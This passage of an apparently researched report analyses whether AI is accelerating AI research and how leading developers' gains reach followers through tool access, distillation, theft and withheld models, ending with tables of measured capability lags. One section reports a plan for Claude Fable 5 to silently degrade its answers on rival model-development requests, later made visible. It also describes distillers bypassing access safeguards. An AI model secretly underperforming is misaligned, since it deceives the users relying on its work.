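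Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's recent history. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, as they reported, their productivity rose about 9% per point. That is too little for a self-sustaining acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

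Their 15% depends on r, which they calculated by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. The table also shows their formula's results for Epoch AI's best guess, that efficiency grows tenfold a year, and for both ends of Epoch's range. These results still assume that inputs triple every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
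|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

At tenfold growth, a true gain of 9% per point would be enough. Inputs may be growing faster now, which would lower r again. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment would probably narrow this range more than any public data.

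METR's results give another way to estimate the gain per point. If AI alone makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, Redwood Research's formula implies that work on algorithms goes about 2.05 times as fast. Spread over at least 16 points, that gain is at most 4.5% per point. Anthropic's work on algorithms could therefore have doubled in speed without the feedback being strong enough to sustain itself. But the gain per point may have risen recently. If nearly all of the speedup came with the last five points, it would be close to 15% per point.

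Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. Suppose it has 60% of the strength needed for a runaway process, which is the ratio of 9% to 15%. A 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If the company keeps adding people and chips at the usual rate, its algorithms would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without feedback, and then stay at that pace.

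The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that research may need better AI just to maintain its current pace, because ideas get harder to find. He cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues for his estimate, but their own figures imply a much smaller shortfall. Much of the difference could come from assumptions about how much AI helps. If the uplift over those 16 points was 1.3 to 1.6 instead of 4, their formula gives a shortfall of about 5 to 9 times, and several outside estimates from spring 2026 were in or near that range.

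Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR reported one within six weeks. The loop therefore now looks stronger than he thought. His main conclusion could still be right, because METR's results imply 4.5% per point, which is below the 15% threshold by a factor of about 3.4. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

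The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wrote in a preface that he was agnostic because Naam's case rests on many assumptions. He also doubted that the question matters much in practice, since AI is improving so quickly anyway. It matters more in a race between developers, because the same lag in time can mean a small or an enormous gap in capability, depending on the answer.

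Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

### Research needs chips as well as researchers

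A company with a million automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is high, researchers who are short of chips can make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run, but if it is low, they mostly have to wait for chips.

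As an example, give labour L and experiment compute K equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of σ, research output is

(½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

This formula doesn't work at σ = 1, where output is instead the square root of K × L. The table shows how output changes if labour grows and compute doesn't.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
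|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Redwood Research's formula for labour uplift assumes an elasticity of 1. If the true figure is lower, the formula overestimates very large uplifts.

The value of r needed for compounding also depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, r still only has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, and labour and chips have equal weights, doubling the labour raises output by a factor of 1.41, so r has to exceed 2. If it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually stops the acceleration whatever the value of r, unless a fixed number of human researchers would already make ever faster progress without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find this exception fairly implausible.

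METR's results are some evidence against a very low elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights would cap the speed-up of algorithmic work at 2, slightly below the 2.05 calculated above. But the low end of METR's range implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, well below that cap. Anthropic redacted METR's details about bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's researchers are already waiting for chips.

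### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices companies made between 2014 and 2024. They estimated staff numbers, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, giving 27 data points, one per company per year. They looked at how much more research compute companies used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

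One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, which suggests that companies can easily substitute one for the other. At that elasticity, if compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company uses about 380 times as much compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, because a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. This version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so it measures how many large experiments a company can run. If those models also became 380 times larger in the example, the company would run the same number of large experiments per employee as before, even though each one would cost 38 times as much relative to wages. The company would be acting as if it had no substitute for them. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable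 from zero.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no proper data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If the first estimate were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

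The disagreement is about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Forethought is fairly optimistic that they can. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, and more efficient software reduces the computing power any given experiment needs. But more efficient software also makes the best models more powerful, and if experiments have to keep up with those models, a company can't run any more of them than before. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they outgrow the computing power available for training. On fixed hardware, capability then stops improving, however much research AI does.

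Training time could slow the loop too, since a new model can take months to train. Forethought expects this to delay an acceleration but not prevent it, because companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

### Getting more out of each experiment

A company that can't buy more chips can try to get better at choosing experiments, a skill AI researchers call research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, treats taste as the main driver of any explosion in AI capabilities that happens without extra chips. In that model, better coding matters less as compute for experiments runs short, but progress can keep accelerating if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder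 to find.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of this skill by giving AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so that programming ability wouldn't affect the comparison. A model that needs half as much experiment compute as the best human expert to reach the same score is scored as having twice the expert's taste.

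Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the experts' taste (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of their cost per run. Since December 2025, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

If this result carries over to real AI research, it considerably weakens the argument that scarce chips limit research. In the equal-weight example with an elasticity of 0.5, getting 2.3 times as much from each experiment raises the upper limit on research output from 2 to 4.6. Another doubling over three months would raise it to 9.2.

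There are good reasons for doubt, however. Each run could use at most 40 hours on one H100 chip, a tiny fraction of what leading companies use for their experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate assumes that small experiments aren't enough. The models' final scores also haven't accelerated, and have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be right, because if scores rise slowly near the end of a run, a slightly better score takes much more compute to reach. But a company that wants a better model, rather than the same model at a lower cost, may care more about the slower trend.

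Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves, and choosing a worthwhile problem is probably harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Models may do better on actual research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison from April 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

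Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models fully met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Epoch AI's work differs from training models, but these weaknesses would matter in an AI company too.

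The November results also suggest that a point on the index may correspond to much more research at one company than at another, which is a problem for any estimate based on index points. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly the same ECI score, but Fable did 17 points better on Epoch AI's real work.

AI could also be excellent at one part of research and mediocre at the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that process can never make training more than twice as efficient. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs. A growth spurt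 could look like compounding progress for several months before it ended.

### What each outcome means for a follower

Suppose research becomes fully automated, hardware stays fixed, and the leader's first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. The follower has the same chips and takes the same path four months later. If each doubling adds 4.5 ECI points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the capability gap develops as follows.

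| Months since the leader automated its research | Gap at r = 2 | Gap at r = 1 | Gap at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 7 points | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 12 | 16 points | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |

The lag is four months in every cell. When r is above 1, those four months represent more and more progress, so a follower that never loses any time can still be badly outclassed for a while. They represent less and less progress when r is below 1. But real companies keep buying chips, so their pace would probably level off rather than fall towards zero, and the gap would stop growing rather than disappear.

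If the follower has only half the leader's chips, strong feedback leaves it further behind in points, but weak feedback may leave it further behind in months. This assumes that both companies automate their research at the same time with equally good software, and that half the chips means half the research. The follower then takes twice as long to make the same progress. At r = 2, the leader's whole climb would take less than 14 months in this example, so the lag could never exceed 14 months, although the gap in points would become enormous. At r = 0.7, the gap could never exceed about 10 points, but the lag would keep growing for as long as the race went on.

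The elasticity determines how much a better model helps the leader. Suppose AI gives the follower ten times its original research labour and the leader twenty times, both have the same number of chips, and labour and chips are weighted equally. At an elasticity of 1, the leader's research goes 41% faster than the follower's. At 0.5 it goes only 5% faster, because both companies are mostly waiting for experiments. Extra chips would then help the follower much more than a better model that only works faster.

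If both companies have ten times the labour but the leader's model has better taste and gets twice as much out of each experiment, the leader's research goes 83% faster than the follower's at an elasticity of 0.5. Doubling the leader's experiment compute would have the same effect. A follower short of chips would therefore gain most from the leader's model by using it to choose experiments, which takes far fewer copies than automating all of its research.

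## How much of a leader's gain reaches followers

A follower needs access to the leader's model to use it for choosing experiments. Often it gets something less useful, such as a large collection of the model's answers or a rough idea of how the leader trained it. These improve the follower's next model but don't speed up its research, and the difference between those two benefits grows with time.

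In the earlier invented example, the leader has just reached level 100, the follower is four months behind at 96, and the leader's pace doubles from one point a month to two. Suppose the follower's own models never speed up its research.

| What the follower gets from the leader | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 14 months |
| Two points of capability, once | 7 months | 13 months |
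| Half of the speed-up | 5 months | 8 months |

Copying two points' worth of capability once saves the follower one month, however long the race goes on. Getting half of the leader's speed-up saves three months in the first year and a total of six by the end of the second. The follower could save as much time by copying two points' worth every four months, but it would need new material from the leader each time.

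### Buying the leader's tools

Buying access to a leader's AI tools is the quickest legal way for a follower to share in faster research. Microsoft, which trains its own models, saw a modest gain in output when its engineers used Anthropic's Claude Code, but few of those engineers train models. There is little public evidence about which tools followers' research staff use for their own coding, so outsiders can't say how much followers gain from this access.

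According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Resellers get around the ban with networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed customers' requests together to make them harder to trace. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive prompts, which are a sign that someone is collecting training data, but an engineer who wants help with a bug doesn't produce that pattern. The ban therefore probably makes Claude more expensive and less reliable for Chinese researchers without keeping them from using it.

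Anthropic's terms also forbid customers everywhere from using Claude to develop competing models. In June 2026 the company tried to enforce this through the model itself. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card, or technical description, of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic would make Claude less effective, without telling the user, on requests about frontier model development, such as building software for large training runs or designing AI chips. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would affect roughly a third of their requests. AI developers probably use it more than average, so the real share would be smaller.

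This is a partial answer to Whitfill's question about how a company could enforce such a ban. The filter seems to obstruct few other customers, but only because it doesn't restrict most programming requests. A rival's engineer who asks for help with data-processing code still gets the full model.

Researchers were angry about a tool that would secretly do worse work, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy within days. Fortune (2026) reports that flagged requests now visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That is fairer to customers, but it also lets a rival see which requests to reword. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's rule: the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else may. That would certainly shrink the lag, but it is hard to see why a leader would agree.

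### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation needs less cooperation from the leader. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought skills in coding and using software tools, which also help most with AI research.

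Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in Moonshot's case, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check those records. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. There is other evidence that the practice is common. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output in training (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

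People dispute whether this counts as theft, but the label doesn't change the effect on the lag. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the American open model Olmo, writes that training on the output of any model you don't own is arguably distillation. He recalls that American academics and open-model developers used to worry about breaking the same terms of service, and that no one took action against the smaller developers.

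Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably in the later stages of training. But the volume alone doesn't quite show that DeepSeek's share was negligible. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion can be enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. However, in some exchanges DeepSeek asked Claude only to grade answers, and those were probably much shorter.

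How well distillation works depends on the size of the student model and on the test. The table shows the results of using R1 as the teacher for versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
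| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI finds that this kind of training cut the computing power needed by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test, which suggests that a single test is a poor guide to the overall saving. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its method. Epoch AI guesses from this limited evidence that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold overall, but probably not tenfold.

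At the growth rates used earlier for computing power and algorithms, that guess translates to about five and a half months for a threefold saving and about eight months for a fivefold saving. Both are longer than the average lag of four months for open-weight models. Lambert would probably consider these estimates too large, since he doubts that distillation is a crucial factor or that its effect on the lag would be easy to measure.

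His best argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power, and another company's answers can't replace them. Claude's answers can also make a student model worse, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand, so a follower needs skill to use them well. But a follower that buys answers is in effect renting the leader's chips. For a company with plenty of money and few chips, that is much easier than smuggling hardware.

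A follower can start collecting data from a leader's new model very quickly. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. Training on the data takes longer, perhaps months for a new flagship model.

Distillation mostly gives a follower capabilities that the leader's model already has. It can speed up the follower's research only indirectly, when its engineers start using the distilled model for their own coding. By then the leader may well have a better model. DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader is an exception, because Claude was doing part of the training work.

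### What happened when leaders tightened access

Lambert doubted in February that anyone could fully stop distillation. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone by September, nearly seven times its February figure. In October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%.

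One of these methods protects the record of Claude's reasoning as it works on an answer. Distillers had been editing the conversation around this record to extract training material, a well-known technique. Anthropic now blocks such edits for new accounts on several models, and for every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The US government had done less by October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that it had neither put the Chinese open-weight companies on its trade blacklist over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on the practice.

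A 90% cut in exchanges might not be enough to hurt Moonshot. On Lambert's assumption about length, 23 million exchanges contain 230 to 575 billion tokens. A 90% cut would leave 23 to 58 billion, still more than the 20 billion that one stage of Olmo 3's training used. A 99% cut would leave about 2 to 6 billion, close to the amount that was enough to distil R1. So if the defences have hurt Moonshot, either the cut was near the top of Anthropic's range or the lost reasoning records were worth much more than the average answer.

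Safeguards against distillation do seem to have hurt followers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed that company's work too, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. A leader's safeguards are evidently less effective when its closest competitors don't adopt the same ones.

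The evidence is still thin, and a second restriction makes it harder to interpret. Since 19 November, data centres outside China have needed an American licence to supply Chinese AI companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. This rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. That delay would come from losing access to chips, so it wouldn't measure how much distillation had helped. Zhipu has also found a way to manage with less computing power. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and a new design that the company says lets it match models three or four times as large.

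### Rebuilding the leader's methods

A follower can also work out for itself how the leader did something. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and according to Epoch AI, several companies had their own reasoning models within months. In seven months, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, although little information about it was public.

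Learning that something is possible helps, because a company can then commit people and chips to it with less risk. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need about three months for a training run, so a four-month lag for a reasoning model is close to the minimum. Getting the full benefit may take much longer. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic's late gains from reinforcement learning, even one of the best-funded developers needed a year.

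Copying doesn't remove the cost of research either. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could learn what they needed from others.

People who change jobs take methods with them, including details that never appear in a paper. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a French developer with far fewer chips. But researchers also move from poorer organisations to richer ones, and Epoch AI doubts that the exchange favours followers much. A researcher who leaves also loses access to the leader's internal model and its help with research.

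Most of these methods give a follower a one-time gain, a better model for the same computing power. Knowledge of how to organise research around AI could speed up a follower's research for as long as it remains useful. A researcher who has learned to direct dozens of agents, or knows which decisions agents can be trusted with, could bring that knowledge to a new employer. There don't seem to be any measurements of how quickly it spreads.

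### Stealing models and methods

A follower that steals a model's weights gets both its finished capability and the ability to do research faster. Theft is the only way to get a model that the leader has never released, and the leader can't use filters or account bans to limit what the follower does with it. The follower still needs chips to run the model.

A single theft can save a follower no more time than it was behind. A follower four months behind would have built an equally good model in four months anyway, so the theft saves it four months. If the leader then builds a better model and secures it, the stolen one loses its value as a research tool. To keep pace with the leader, the follower has to steal again or have someone inside the company, as DeepCent does for a while in *AI 2027*. Stolen training methods stay useful for longer, but the follower gains nothing from them until it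 completes a training run of its own.

Public evidence can't show how common model theft is, because successful thieves keep quiet and their victims may not notice. Theft becomes more attractive as leaders close off the legal and semi-legal ways of using their models.

### What leaders hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected customers, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's own staff were already using it in their research. Anthropic released a restricted public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The delay was for safety, but rivals still had to wait two months. In the earlier example, where the pace of research doubled, a delay that long left the follower three months behind instead of two.

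Researchers had expected something like this. Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or the government, or expected something in between. (The paper's abstract says that 17 of all 25 expected advanced research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments, perhaps because it counts some of the mixed answers.)

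Participants mentioned the wish to keep a competitive advantage in 12 interviews and a shortage of chips in ten. One reasoned that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling it to customers at the ordinary price would be a waste. In ten interviews, participants mentioned the opposite pressure, the need for money. A startup founder said that leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue.

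The most accurate prediction so far was perhaps that companies would train a large model, keep it to themselves and sell weaker versions made from it. Fable 5 is close to this, since it is a limited version of a stronger model. Anthropic has kept selling its models, as the founder expected, but now restricts some of the uses that would help rivals most.

Companies can withhold information as well as models. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because it "could accelerate other AI developers", and a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, arguing that Anthropic could share the material with the committee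 without publishing it, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

If Anthropic is right about the effect, a written description of its research is enough to speed up a rival, and secrecy protects part of its lead. But the company also calls the material commercially sensitive, so the redactions alone don't prove that rivals would gain much. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details when it can't judge their value to a competitor.

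### How to measure the share that leaks

Replacing Sytsma's assumption about leakage with a measurement would require three speeds: the leader's, the follower's with the leader's models, and the follower's with only its own. Suppose AI makes the leader's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the follower's 1.3 times as fast with its own models and 1.5 times as fast with the leader's. The follower then gets about 70% of the leader's speed-up, but only part of that leaked, because it would have had more than 40% without the leader's models. Access to those models closed half of the gap between 1.3 and 1.7.

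An American follower could adapt the team experiment described earlier by giving some teams the leader's newest model and others only the follower's own. This would measure how much access to the tools helps, but not how much the follower gained from methods it had copied years before.

The restrictions of autumn 2026 may provide a rough test of whether distillation or chips matter more to Chinese developers. Moonshot rents computing power abroad, while Zhipu has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips. Both face the new defences against distillation, but the November rule should hurt Moonshot more. If the two slow down by similar amounts, the defences against distillation are the more likely cause, but if Moonshot slows down much more, chips probably matter more.

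The way the gap changes over time would also help show what kind of help a follower has lost. A follower that has lost only a supply of finished answers should fall back by some number of months and then stay that far behind, as long as its own research moves as fast as the leader's. One that has lost help with the research itself should keep falling further behind. Telling these apart will take several releases from each company, which at Moonshot's usual interval means waiting until at least late 2027.

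## What the measured lags show

Several groups measure how far followers trail leading developers, and their results from the past year range from a few weeks to ten months. Some compare open-weight models with closed ones, and others compare Chinese models with American ones. The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so both comparisons largely cover the same companies.

### Open-weight models against closed ones

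In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it reported a slightly larger gap of four months and 8 points, but one statistical choice affects the estimated lag more than that. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counts the open-weight model as equal if that model scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag in the May report would be six months instead of four.

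Some individual scores suggest that the lag was shrinking. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 reached 147.3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. Yet in both months the best closed model was just under 8 points ahead. If leader and follower had sped up at the same time, we would expect a shorter lag with the same gap. But these are only two pairs of models, and each score is uncertain by several points.

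A comparison of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026 found longer lags. The researchers counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each 5% step in a benchmark's score. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't look up. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since.

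The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. Closed developers also had some exposure to two of the private tests. Still, the lag follows a similar path on the public and private tests, which makes its growth since early 2025 more believable.

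In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a trend line to the lag on a single general index and found that it would reach zero on that date. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate tests, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

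Followers seem to have caught up somewhat in computer security by the summer of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

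AISI warned that open-weight models might not match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills, based on different tests from AISI's. It also listed a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, which at least suggests the longer lags aren't limited to security.

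### Chinese models against American ones

The record-low gaps that newspapers reported between June and October 2026 come from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 10–15% on average over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. The gap reached a new low of 3% in October, a figure that 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) traces to LiveBench, a ranking based on questions and puzzles. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. DeepSeek's score was about 3% lower, but its model lost about 14% more marks.

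These are records only within Bloomberg's series. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March, months before Bloomberg's figure came close to that.

The most dramatic coverage came in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that, according to the evaluator Arena, K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building website interfaces. Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

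The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found longer lags. Its April evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. So the followers probably caught up somewhat before the summer, but the lead was still much longer than a few weeks. The nine-month lag Ahmed reported in late November is the upper end of a forecast, so it doesn't show that the lag had already grown.

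The newest warnings rely on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the best Chinese model was 4 points behind the best model overall in January. On 8 December the gap was 18 points, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and MiniMax-M4 at 47. The number of Chinese models in the top ten fell from three in January to none in December.

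Much of this change comes from a new version of the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model was 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one. The open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was also the best Chinese model, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. It had ranked fourth on the old version (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). The gap has therefore grown 15 points since its low in October, of which 9 came from changing the test and 6 appeared over the next six weeks on version 5.

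The table lists these measurements in order, along with a figure from a Mozilla report that Tom's Hardware covered in September (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

| Period or date | Source | Comparison | Lag or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, ECI | 3 months, 7 points |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Open and closed, cyber skills | 6–10 months |
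| January 2026 | 虎嗅网 | China and US, Artificial Analysis index | 4 points |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, ECI | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule), 8 points |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months |
| Spring 2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Open and closed | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| May 2026 | ChinaTechNews | China and US, Bloomberg Intelligence | 9% |
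| June 2026 | ChinaTechNews | China and US, Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | 6 months (4 in cyber skills) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | 观察者网 | China and US, LiveBench | 3% |
| September 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight and leading models, Mozilla | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
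| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| 27 October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Open and closed, old and new index | 3 and 12 points |
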